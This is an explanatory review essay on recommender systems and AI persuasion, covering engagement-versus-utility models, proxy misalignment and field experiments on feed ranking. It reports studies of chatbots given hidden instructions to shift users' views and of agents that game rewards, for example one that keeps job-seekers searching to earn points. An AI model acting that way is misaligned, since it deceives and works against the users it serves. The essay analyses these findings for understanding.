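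In *Reply to Eckles et al*, Matz and colleagues accepted that such algorithms can threaten the validity of field studies, but argued that they were unlikely to account for this pattern of results. The pattern is some evidence for their view, since matching helped in more than one campaign and with different traits. But the crossword campaign also gives the critics some support. In the audience low in openness, the matched advertisement reached 18,210 people and the mismatched one 8,926. Differences in price or budget could explain this gap, but this audience also produced most of the effect on installations. The study shows that matched campaigns sold more, but not how much of the increase came from changing people's minds.

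The operator has little reason to care whether the platform found women who already wanted the product or turned reluctant women into buyers by appealing to their personalities, because the sales figures look the same. The difference matters a good deal to the users. The platform was helping the first group to trade, but it was nudging the second, possibly against their interests.

Matz and colleagues also had to write their advertisements for whole audiences. In a later experiment, reported in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, ChatGPT wrote a separate advertisement for each participant based on that person's personality scores.

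### How persuasive are chatbots?

Experiments with chatbots can avoid the problem of delivery because researchers can randomly assign people to conversation partners. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report four such experiments, totaling 18,978 conversations, in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In the first three, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. The comparison group chatted about a neutral topic.

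Ordinary crowd workers moved opinion by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, and elite debaters, including four world champions, by 8.3. The debaters had chosen the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. The AI systems still beat them by 4.6 points. Coaching the debaters with the help of the AI that had beaten them reduced its lead without eliminating it.

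The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per message, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human message length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters, and the number of checkable factual claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that it had lied or made things up.

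An honest argument and a deceptive one can persuade a user about equally well, and the user often cannot tell them apart. An agent rewarded only for persuading would then have little reason to prefer the honest one.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. People could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for it. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21.

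These effects faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the policy conversations and found that the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. Because a donation or purchase is complete as soon as it is made, this fading protects people's opinions more than their money.

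All of these people had agreed to a conversation on a set topic. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when a chatbot has to find its own opportunities to persuade. They built a general-purpose assistant, recruited American voters to use it for four weeks, and then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups. For eight weeks, one group's assistant had secret instructions to argue against the user's position on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. The other two groups had the ordinary assistant, and one of these also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

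The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by 1 percentage point after the covert persuasion, a change too small to distinguish from zero, and by 21 points after the open conversation.

Part of the explanation is that basic income seldom came up. Velez and colleagues had chosen the topic for its many links to everyday matters, but after five weeks only a third of the covert group had been in a conversation that mentioned it. They then added an economics story to every user's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, but the share had still reached only 60% by the end.

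But low exposure cannot be the whole explanation. If the entire effect fell on that 60%, it would be about 0.06 standard deviations per person, a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. The covert mentions were also brief, with at most one in any relevant session. In a separate test on the same platform, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with an assistant instructed to present it favourably. These conversations moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, so hidden instructions can work when the user is already talking about the subject.

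Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments with arranged conversations probably overstate the danger that chatbots pose to democracy. This is reassuring about an operator that wants to shift its users' politics unnoticed. It is less reassuring about commerce, because someone who asks a shopping agent which washing machine to buy has already raised the one subject on which the agent's reward depends.

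## Why can more clicks and viewing time leave a user worse off?

An agent can fail its user even when its operator wants only the user's good and has no conflicting incentive, such as a commission on sales. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) traces this kind of failure to the revealed-preference assumption that people choose what they want. An operator who accepts this assumption will conclude that a longer visit was better for the user.

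Their counterexample is a party guest who absent-mindedly eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host concludes that the guest loves chips and refills the bowl, but the guest was hoping someone would move it out of reach. Refilling the bowl would have been fine if it had held salad. The host means well, and a browser plugin that a user installed to re-rank a feed on their own behalf could make the same mistake if it had only the user's past behaviour to learn from.

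### A user in two minds

Kleinberg and colleagues divide the user into two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item on the screen. System 2 looks ahead and decides whether to visit the platform. The names come from psychology, but the model uses only this division. Kleinberg and colleagues treat system 2's preferences as the user's own, so "utility" below means how well an outcome satisfies what the user wants on reflection.

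The user moves through a feed one item at a time, and four numbers describe the visit:

- **v** is the average value of an item while the user still wants more.
- **W** is the value of whatever else the user could do in the time one item takes.
- **q** is the chance, after each item, that the user still wants more.
- **p** is the chance that an item appeals to impulse, so that the user goes straight on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call this moreishness.

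A visit has two phases. In the first, the user still wants more. The chance of having had enough after any item is 1 − q, so this phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, just as a die takes six throws on average to show a six. Each item brings v and costs W, for a total gain of (v − W)/(1 − q). In the second phase, further items are worth nothing to the user, but impulse may keep them watching. The chance of at least one extra item is p, of at least two p², and so on, which makes p + p² + p³ + … = p/(1 − p) extra items on average, each costing W. Adding the phases gives

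Expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Expected net utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − Wp/(1 − p)

If the second figure is negative, system 2 foresees this and the user stays away.

Suppose v = 1.5, W = 1 and q = 0.8. The user then wants five items on average and gains 2.5 from them. The table shows the effect of making the content more moreish.

| p | Items per session | User's net utility |
|---|---|---|
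| 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 0.7 | 7.3 | 0.17 |
| 0.75 | 0 (a visit would last 8) | 0 (a visit would bring −0.5) |

As an operator tries increasingly moreish content, sessions grow steadily longer until p reaches about 0.71, when the user quits. Sessions are longest just before that point, at 7.5 items, but by then they are worth almost nothing to the user. Kleinberg and colleagues see the same pattern in heavy users who suddenly delete their accounts.

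Better content can also lengthen sessions. If it raises q from 0.8 to about 0.84 while p stays at 0.5, the average session again grows from 6 items to 7.3. The operator sees the same increase as before, but the user's utility rises from 1.5 to about 2.2 instead of falling to 0.17.

In this model, a user who judges the service accurately never does worse than by staying away, but still misses out on the better service they could have had. A user ends up below zero only by underestimating p or by arriving without deciding to, for example by opening a video that a friend has embedded in a message. Users can also protect themselves without quitting. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) models users who choose deliberately whether to engage but impulsively for how long, and examines how much foresight they need to bring the algorithm into line with their interests.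 Skipping a tempting video today may improve tomorrow's recommendations, but only a patient user will think that worthwhile.

The model leaves out habit and assumes that a user who has had enough gets no value from the next item. Kleinberg and colleagues also analyze a version in which the value of items fades gradually, and the user behaves in much the same way. They do not estimate p for any real service, so the numbers show that engagement and utility can diverge, but not how often they do.

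Siding with system 2 is also open to dispute. A person who plans to watch documentaries every evening but watches comedies instead may be weak-willed, or may have been wrong about what they enjoy. Burr and colleagues go further and suggest that a user may have nothing we could call a real goal or intention. In that case, the formula for net utility would have no settled v.

### When is viewing time a fair guide?

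Moreish content isn't always bad for the user, since an exciting film can be both harder to stop and better to watch. Suppose that v = 1.5 + p, with W and q as before. The user now does best when p is about 0.55, with sessions of 6.2 items and a utility of 4.0. Up to that point, the user's utility rises with session length. But an operator who maximises session length will raise p to about 0.87, where sessions last nearly 12 items and the user's utility is back to zero.

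Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content is worse for the user than the best content available, it must be more moreish, or hold the user's interest for longer while giving less value per item, or both. The second case doesn't involve impulse. Suppose someone wants to mend a tap, and the time each video takes is worth 1 to them. One short video worth 3 gives a net gain of 2. A series that spreads the same lesson over ten videos on average, each worth 1.1, gives a net gain of only 1 but ten times the engagement.

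They also show that engagement is a fair proxy when no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. Suppose that p never exceeds 0.05, that the average value of every kind of content is within 0.02 of 1.5, and that the best sessions for the user last five items. By their formula, the user then loses at most 0.28 when engagement is maximised, compared with a total gain of around 2.5. A catalogue of similar language exercises might meet these conditions, but a video site that offers both celebrity gossip and surgery lectures almost certainly does not.

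Design matters as well as content. Autoplay raises p even if the videos stay the same. A menu of suggestions makes the user stop and choose, but each extra thumbnail adds to the risk of an impulsive click. If each one has a 20% chance of triggering such a click, the chance that at least one does so is 36% with two thumbnails and 74% with six. The menu size that maximises engagement therefore tends to be larger than the size that is best for the user. There are exceptions, because a longer menu also gives system 2 better options. Kleinberg and colleagues construct a case in which the user watches less and gains more from the larger menu.

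### What BBC readers clicked on

In *What Makes Us Click?* (2012), Hensinger, Flaounas and Cristianini compared readers' clicks with their choice of news outlet. They collected a year of articles from six outlets, including the BBC, and paired top stories from the same outlet and day. Only one article in each pair had also made the outlet's list of most-clicked stories. A program learned formulas that scored articles by the words in their headlines and short descriptions, and that tended to give the more popular article the higher score. The formulas were not very accurate, but several months later most of them still picked the more popular article in over 60% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

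Hensinger and colleagues then used the BBC formula to score a year of top stories from 33 British and American outlets. The Daily Mirror came first, followed by the Daily Mail and the Sun, all tabloids. The BBC came 25th.

Burr and colleagues, one of whom was also one of the experimenters, ask why these people don't just read the tabloids. They suggest that readers may be unable to resist tabloid-style stories even though they don't look for them. If so, agents that learn from clicks learn people's weaknesses instead of what they want.

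There are less worrying explanations. The BBC's feed of top stories carried about 126 articles a day, and the BBC's most-clicked articles scored about as high as the Mirror's top stories, so readers who wanted clickable stories could find them without leaving the BBC. Hensinger and colleagues also caution that their data concern what makes people click on an article, not what makes them choose an outlet. Someone might pick the BBC because they trust it and then open the lightest story on the page, and both choices could be deliberate. A headline saying that interest rates have stayed the same also gives readers the news without a click. And since nobody in the data was choosing between a BBC story and a Mirror story, the ranking depends on applying a rather weak formula to newspapers it was not trained on.

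The details also do not quite fit a preference for low-quality news. Two broadsheets, the Daily Telegraph and the Guardian, came fourth and seventh, and among the BBC's own topics politics scored higher than entertainment. The BBC's audience may be unusual in this, since *The Appeal of Politics on Online Readers*, by the same three researchers, found that public-affairs content made an article less appealing to 12 of the 14 audiences modelled. Style may matter more than subject. Across 31 outlets, average appeal correlated at 0.68 with the share of adjectives that carried positive or negative feeling, and the University of Bristol reported a similar preference for emotionally charged language in a follow-up study.

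The experiment shows that readers' clicks can suggest different preferences from their choice of outlet. An agent trained on BBC readers' clicks would make the BBC's front page look more like the Mirror's, even though those readers had chosen the BBC. It is unknown whether they would have regretted the change, because nobody asked them.

### Proxies that leave something out

A click count omits most of what a reader might care about, such as whether the article was true. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general result about proxies that omit part of what matters. In its main example, the designer of a recommender values the sum of four quantities: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Users' attention and screen space are limited, so the model caps the sum of the squares of these quantities at 100. The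 designer rewards the agent only for the first two because they are easier to measure.

The table follows one possible course, with starting values chosen for illustration.

| Stage | Revenue and engagement quality | Diversity and well-being | Agent's reward | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 each | 7 each | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 each | 5 each | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 each | 0 each | 14.1 | 14.1 |

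At first the proxy works well, because the agent builds up neglected qualities and does little harm by reducing plentiful ones. Overall value peaks halfway through. But the agent can still increase its reward, so it continues, and the outcome is worse than the starting point. An operator who checked the results early would have concluded that the proxy was good.

The loss is modest here because diversity and well-being stop falling at zero. The general theorem is harsher. Name any level of overall value, however low, and full optimisation of the proxy will end at or below it, provided that the following conditions hold:

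- More of each quality is always better, but limited resources mean that the agent cannot keep raising some without lowering others.
- The proxy increases with every quality it includes, leaves out at least one, and never changes.
- Gains in some qualities cannot indefinitely make up for losses in the others. This is typical when each further gain is worth less or costs more than the last.
- At least one omitted quality can fall far enough.
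- The agent pushes the proxy as high as it will go.

Real recommenders meet these conditions only partly. Users can leave, which limits how badly the service can treat them, but people who never use it can't escape its effects on their community this way. Operators also change their objectives, as X does with its ranking weights. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that regular changes to the objective can keep overall value rising. At each step, the person in charge must reward the qualities that currently matter most relative to the resources they use. The agent must also move slowly enough between steps and not waste resources. In the example, the designer would have to notice at the midway point that diversity was about to become scarcer than revenue. That requires some measure of diversity, and the designer left diversity out because there wasn't one.

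A proxy that rewards the real goal can still mislead an agent if it also gives a small reward for a step toward that goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves this for a simple setting. For example, a job site's agent might get 100 points when a user finds a job and 5 points for each day the user spends searching. If someone who finds a job does not come back for 1,000 days, helping people quickly earns about 0.1 points a day on average, while keeping them searching earns 5. The agent therefore scores fifty times higher by keeping users from finding jobs, even though finding a job carries the larger reward.

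### Would more behavioural data help?

Lerman (2026) argues in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* that an agent would not learn to tell impulses from considered wants, even with plenty of data. Impulsive reactions are easier to predict than considered ones because they are faster, more frequent and vary less from person to person. People who face too much information rely on mental shortcuts, which makes them even more predictable. A system trained to predict behaviour will therefore be best at predicting impulses, and will favour content that triggers them. Lerman adds that better prediction may even increase the harm to users. The paper bases its argument on earlier research and presents no new data.

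Two problems combine here, and more data can help with one of them. Suppose that 30% of users will click on a piece of gossip. Only 10% would click on a lecture on Roman law, but they would be certain to click. An agent that can't yet tell who they are predicts a 10% chance for everyone and shows everyone the gossip. With longer histories, it can identify the people who like Roman law and show them the lecture. In this example, considered tastes are at a disadvantage only because they are harder to predict.

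More data also reduces noise, but it doesn't correct for behaviour that consistently differs from what the user wants. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), which builds user profiles from behaviour, notes that someone who scrolls past a post may dislike it or may just be busy. It therefore accepts a long-term preference based on implicit feedback only after finding 50 pieces of supporting evidence, compared with 20 when the evidence is explicit. But if someone has opened 50 gossip stories and regretted it each time, a rule like this would make the agent more confident of the wrong conclusion.

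The two-system model shows that recording more sessions does not solve this second problem. Exchanging p and q leaves the whole distribution of session lengths unchanged. Take v = 3.5 and W = 1. A user with q = 0.8 and p = 0.5 watches six items on average and gains 11.5. A user with q = 0.5 and p = 0.8 also watches six on average, but wanted only two of them, and gains 1. An operator could not tell these two users apart from session lengths alone.

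Other kinds of behaviour can reveal that something is wrong. In the earlier example, where v was 1.5 and q was 0.8, suppose that half the users have slightly better things to do, with a W of 1.1 instead of 1. When p rises from 0.5 to 0.7, these users stop coming, because a visit would now be worth less to them than what they could do instead. The average session among those who remain still grows from 6 items to 7.3, but viewing across the whole group falls from 6 items per person to 3.7. An operator who counts visitors as well as minutes will notice the problem.

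*System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, 2024) builds on a related idea and infers utility from whether users come back. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest inserting a pause into the feed. Users who still want more will continue after the pause, while those who were scrolling only on impulse will tend to leave, so many departures after pauses are a sign of moreish content.

Lerman is therefore right about additional clicks and minutes, but the conclusion does not extend to all behavioural data. Lerman cites the work on return visits as one attempt to separate the two kinds of signal. These methods all depend on an assumption about which actions are deliberate, which cannot be determined from the logs. Return visits are good evidence if people decide to come back, but much weaker if a notification or habit brings them.

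Ratings offer another way to separate value from appeal. *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) assumes that both affect people's choices and ratings, but that value counts for more in ratings. Suppose a documentary has a value of 8 and an appeal of 2, while a quiz show has 3 and 7. A viewer who gives value a weight of 0.3 when choosing scores the documentary at 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 2 = 3.8 and the quiz show at 5.8, and so watches the quiz show. If the viewer gives value a weight of 0.8 when rating, the documentary gets 6.8 and the quiz show 3.8. The difference between choices and ratings is evidence of how tempting each programme is. In simulations and on a public set of film ratings, a recommender based on this model did better than one that used choices alone.

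It also did better than one that recommended items by value alone, because people do not always watch what is good for them. One of the three researchers once rented *Lawrence of Arabia*, which runs for nearly four hours, on DVD and returned it unwatched four months later. The researcher finally saw it on a 15-hour flight, where there was little else to do. A helpful agent must therefore consider temptation and what the user would otherwise be doing, as well as value. Anwar and colleagues point out that it may be best to recommend nothing to a student who is putting off revising for an exam.

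## How large is the gap on real platforms?

The alignment gap is the difference between the value a user got and the most the agent could have offered. Nobody has observed the best possible feed for a real person, so researchers compare the ranked feed with something they can observe, such as the latest posts from accounts the person follows, a list of bestsellers, or life without the app. Suppose that a week of a ranked feed is worth 6 to a user, a week of a chronological feed 5, and a week of the best possible feed 9. An experiment that compares the first two will show that ranking makes the user better off by 1, although the alignment gap is 3.

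Researchers outside the companies also have little power to change what people see. Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Platform Field Experiments* that platforms constantly run large experiments but rarely disclose them. Platforms have also worked with only a few selected academics. Surveys and mock feeds give researchers control but are less realistic, and simulations depend on assumptions that often can't be tested. Several of the studies below therefore used browser extensions, which record or rearrange volunteers' feeds on their own computers.

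### What Twitter's ranking promoted

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared the ranked feed on Twitter (now X) with a chronological one in February 2023. The researchers recruited 806 American users, whose browsers collected the first ten tweets of their ranked feed and the ten latest tweets from accounts they followed. The users then saw the tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it. Some took part up to four times, which produced 1,730 pairs of timelines. The researchers' 2023 preprint gives the raw figures.

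| Measure | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets hostile to the author's political opponents | 8.5% | 11.6% |
| Political tweets that expressed anger | 52% | 62% |
| How much users wanted such tweets (yes = 1, indifferent = 0, no = −1) | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| The same, for political tweets only | 0.52 | 0.47 |

Users wanted most of what they saw in both the ranked and chronological feeds. They slightly preferred the ranked feed overall, but liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed. Twitter's own experiments had found that ranking increased the time people spent on the platform, so on politics, engagement conflicted with what users said they wanted. About 30% of timelines contained no political tweets, so this conflict did not affect everyone.

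The ranked tweets also made readers feel worse about the other political side, by 0.17 standard deviations (SD). If people's scores follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.1 SD moves an average person past about 4% of the others. Readers felt angrier (0.27 SD) but also a little happier (0.12 SD). Milli and colleagues had expected ranking to make readers happier and less angry, because they thought people return to a service that makes them feel good.

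Milli and colleagues then built a third timeline for each user by choosing the ten tweets the user most wanted to see from the same twenty or so. This timeline is the study's nearest approximation to the best feed available. It contained less anger and less partisan hostility than the ranked feed, and more happiness. However, it became less partisan almost entirely by dropping tweets from the user's opponents, and less hostile by dropping attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the ranked feed. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without partisan hostility, instead of at random, they greatly reduced that hostility without making the feed more one-sided.

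The third timeline probably understates what a platform could achieve, because a platform could choose from far more than twenty tweets. The sample was also younger and more Democratic than American Twitter users as a whole.

Twitter may not have ranked the feed by engagement alone. Elon Musk, who had bought the company the previous autumn, wrote 1,387 of the tweets in the ranked timelines, or about 8%, compared with 151 in the chronological ones. The news site Platformer alleged at the time that Twitter was artificially boosting Musk's tweets, but Musk denied it. If the allegation was true, some of the difference between the two feeds reflects the owner's wishes rather than the effect of rewarding clicks and replies.

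### Users' values and the feed

Asking users about single tweets may miss their broader commitments. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 715 American users of X about how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and the preservation of nature. The study then used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts from the accounts each person followed, and estimated which values made a post more likely to appear in the ranked feed.

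They compared the results with each user's own ordering of the values using a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orderings, −1 for opposite ones, and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation with users' values was 0.30 for the posts of followed accounts, while it was −0.15 for the values that the ranking promoted. So people had chosen accounts that broadly suited them, and the algorithm then tended to pick the posts that suited them less. For instance, it promoted posts about tradition and obeying rules and demoted posts about caring.

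The mismatch was mostly among Democrats. The correlation was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans, compared with −0.20 and +0.04 in a replication. Users of both parties also overestimated how well the feed matched their values.

Epstein and colleagues suspect that arguments are responsible. The posts that people liked and reposted fitted their values fairly well, but the posts they replied to did not, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative (−0.07). Because X's ranking weights replies heavily, a user who argues with an infuriating post may be shown more like it, reply to those, and be shown still more. This loop is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The individual engagement data cover only 961 likes, reposts and replies by 149 people, and Epstein and colleagues say that the mechanism still needs a causal test.

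A poor match with someone's values also doesn't necessarily make that person worse off. Someone who cares a lot about nature may open X to read about football. The mismatch is most worrying when combined with Milli and colleagues' result, because the users in that study said directly that they wanted the ranked political tweets less.

### Would people rather use these apps less?

The economics paper *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) describes an experiment with about 2,000 American adults who had Android phones. Some received money for cutting their use of social media and similar apps for a few weeks, and some received a tool for limiting their own future use. Those who were paid continued to use the apps less after the payments stopped, which suggests that use is partly habit. Those who had the tool used it and cut their use substantially, which they would have had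 no reason to do if they had already been spending only as much time on the apps as they wanted.

Allcott and colleagues use these responses and an economic model of habit and temptation to estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. This is the closest anyone has come to measuring the impulsive extra viewing in Kleinberg and colleagues' two-system model. The estimate is a share of time, so it does not measure how much welfare users lose, which could be a lot or very little. It also covers everything that makes a phone hard to put down, including messages from friends, so it does not show how much of the excess a different ranking would remove.

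In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues offered American college students money to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. On average, students wanted $59 to give up TikTok and $47 to give up Instagram while other students stayed on. But they would have paid $28 and $10 respectively for other students to leave along with them, a preference that no study of an individual's habits can detect.

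The first pair of figures makes the platforms look valuable and the second makes them look harmful, although both come from the same kind of user judging the same apps. Many students used TikTok largely because being the only one not on it would have been worse. Even an agent that served one student perfectly could not solve that problem by improving that student's feed.

### What is a personalised recommendation worth?

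The case for recommenders starts from the size of the catalogue. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026) estimated what people would watch if Netflix replaced its recommender with a simpler one. They used a model of viewing choices fitted to data from two million American users and about 7,000 films and series.

| Replacement | Change in engagement |
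|---|---|
| The type of algorithm Netflix used ten years earlier | −4% |
| The most popular titles, the same for everyone | −12% |
| Random titles | −16% |

These are simulations, but Zielnicki and colleagues checked the model against a randomised experiment in which Netflix showed some categories more or less often. The model's predictions of how viewers would switch between titles had a correlation of 0.86 with the experiment's results.

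They also asked why people who are recommended a title are so much more likely to watch it than an average user who is not. Most of the difference comes from matching titles to people. About 51% exists because the system picks people who were already inclined to watch the title, and another 42% because it finds people on whom the recommendation has an unusually large effect. Only 7% comes from the boost a recommendation would give any user.

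Some of this is surely good service, but a person may respond strongly to a recommendation because it solves a problem or because it is hard to resist. Zielnicki and colleagues model a recommendation as a bonus added to a title's appeal. Because they don't specify where the bonus comes from, they decline to make precise claims about its value to users. They do expect that a service that keeps more subscribers generally makes them better off. Five of the six researchers worked at Netflix and held a financial stake in it.

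Still, Netflix gives less reason for suspicion than an advertising-funded feed. Subscribers pay a fixed fee, so an extra hour of viewing adds no subscription income unless it helps keep them subscribed. The model also treats each day as a single choice between one title and nothing, so a long evening of autoplay counts no more than one film.

A field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues on Wayfair, an online shop for furniture and household goods, comes closer to measuring welfare. They estimated consumer surplus, the difference between what a purchase is worth to buyers and what they pay for it. According to *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026), personalised rankings produced substantial gains over showing everyone the bestsellers first, but the gains were unevenly spread.

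Estimates of consumer surplus normally rely on the assumption that people buy what is good for them. This is safer to assume for a sofa than for the next video in a feed, because a sofa costs money and people usually think before ordering one. The Wayfair result is therefore good evidence that ranking can help people who know roughly what they are looking for, but weak evidence about its effect on people who open an app with nothing in mind.

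### Switching the ranking off

One way to test whether ranking by engagement does serious harm is to remove it. During the 2020 American election, Guess and colleagues, working with Meta, replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw a considerably different mix of political content, but their polarisation and political attitudes did not detectably change. In related experiments with Meta, researchers removed reshared posts or demoted politically like-minded sources, and also found no effect on attitudes.

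These results are strong evidence that a few months of a ranked feed do not determine how much voters dislike each other. They are less direct evidence about the alignment gap, because a user can dislike a feed, or waste time on it, without becoming more partisan.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, noticed another limitation. An experiment that switches ranking off starts with people who have already used it, perhaps for years. In the summer of 2023, Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Since 24% had been using the chronological feed beforehand, the researchers could study the effect of switching ranking on as well as off.

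Switching ranking on increased engagement by 0.14 SD and moved opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 SD. For example, people became 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Switching ranking off changed none of these opinions, and neither switch affected partisanship, hostility between the parties or people's reported well-being.

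Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to whom people follow. The ranking promoted posts by political activists and cut the share from news organisations from 27% to 11%. Users who switched to it began to follow more conservative activists. As a result, even their chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than those of users who had never switched. Turning the ranking off does not undo those follows. This could also explain the lack of political effects in the Meta experiments, although people who choose a chronological feed may simply react differently from those who keep the default.

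The study does not show whether the change of opinion was bad for users, some of whom might say they had learned something. People who moved to a more engaging feed did not report being noticeably worse or better off seven weeks later, which is evidence against large effects on well-being.

### Reranking the feed

A chronological feed is a poor stand-in for a feed designed to serve users because it has its own faults, such as favouring accounts that post constantly. Researchers have recently begun to test other rankings on people's real accounts. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to move hostile and antidemocratic political posts up or down in participants' X feeds. After little more than a week, this had changed participants' feelings towards the opposing party by about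 2 degrees on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Moving these posts down did not reduce how much participants liked and shared.

The largest test so far ran for six months around the 2024 US election. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 9,386 people to the ordinary feeds of Facebook, Reddit and X or to one of five alternatives. Two alternatives promoted posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning, and one of them also demoted insults and moral outrage. A third added news from 95 credible sources with varied political leanings. The fourth replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes about the parties, and the fifth replaced them with posts that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value.

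Across the five alternative rankings, the difference between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other fell by 1.5 degrees. This difference has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year in the United States over the past four decades, so the fall was equivalent to about two and a half years of growth. The effect on the full index of polarisation was only 0.027 standard deviations.

The effects on users themselves were less encouraging. Stray and colleagues asked whether people had recently learned something useful on each platform, made a meaningful connection, seen something that affected them badly, or seen something they considered bad for the world. An index of the answers worsened slightly, by 0.038 SD. The added news and the stereotype-challenging posts were mainly responsible, perhaps because news is often unpleasant and because these posts displaced ones from accounts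 people followed. A standard well-being questionnaire, which asks how often people feel cheerful, calm and rested, showed no effect.

A feed that is better for society may therefore be slightly worse for its reader, but the two aims do not always conflict. The ranking that favoured constructive posts and demoted outrage reduced polarisation by 0.042 SD without a statistically significant fall in reported experience.

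Stray and colleagues also recorded how long people actively used each site. The alternatives reduced use by about 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, but increased it by 19 seconds on X. If outsiders can make people stay longer by rearranging X's posts, the company's own ranking was not maximising time on the site. Some of what users dislike about a feed may therefore bring the operator no extra viewing time. An operator that could identify this part of the gap could remove it without losing revenue from longer visits.

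### Why do the estimates differ?

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies define the user's utility differently. Lerman distinguishes what people do, what they prefer and what they value, and argues that researchers often confuse them. The Netflix figures concern what people do, Milli and colleagues' ratings concern what they prefer, and Epstein and colleagues' correlations concern what they value. A recommender can score well on the first and badly on the other two, so the studies can reach different results without any of them being wrong.

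A feed can easily change how someone feels about the tweet they have just read, but how cheerful they felt over the past fortnight also depends on their work, health and family. The absence of an effect on well-being is therefore consistent with a real gap in the quality of the feed, though it limits how much that gap can matter to the average user's life as a whole. A minority could still be badly affected, and Gauthier and colleagues warn that their sample is too small to compare types of user reliably.

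Timing can bias the estimates in either direction. Milli and colleagues asked about feelings immediately after each tweet, and those feelings may fade within the hour. Habits and lists of followed accounts take longer to build up. Stray and colleagues cite industry experience that users need about three months to adjust to a new ranking, which would make a ten-day experiment too short and their own six-month experiment about long enough. Years of ranking have also shaped the chronological feeds used for comparison, because people follow accounts that the algorithm first showed them and authors learn to write what it promotes. Both effects make the two feeds more alike, which shrinks the measured difference.

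Browser extensions weaken the effects further because most people use social media mainly on their phones, where Stray and colleagues could not alter the feeds. Many participants also lost interest. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and 3,739 answered the final survey, although those who left did not differ measurably from those who stayed.

The hardest effects to measure are those that appear only when everyone's feed changes. A volunteer with a gentler ranking still reads posts by people writing for the old one. If a platform demoted outrage for all its users, politicians and journalists would have less reason to produce it, and Stray and colleagues expect the benefits would then be larger than those they measured. The prediction is reasonable, but nobody has tested it on a major platform. The TikTok experiment shows how misleading studying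 one user at a time can be.

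## When does an agent gain by changing what the user wants?

Influencing a single click barely changes the user, but years of recommendations may alter what a person believes or enjoys. Burr and colleagues call these lasting changes second-order effects. In their account, the changes are an unintended by-product of the agent earning its reward from immediate clicks.

By-products can accumulate through feedback. A reader opens a mildly partisan article, the agent offers more of the same, the reader's views harden a little, and the next article they open is more partisan still. Burr and colleagues think people are susceptible to this because they treat the articles they see as a fair sample of current opinion, although the agent chose those articles for their chance of a click. A similar loop can alter tastes or habits. Someone who occasionally finds something delightful in an app checks it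 more often, and each visit gives the agent more information about what brings them back. Not every interaction reinforces itself in this way. Someone who books a holiday on a travel site no longer needs the site and leaves.

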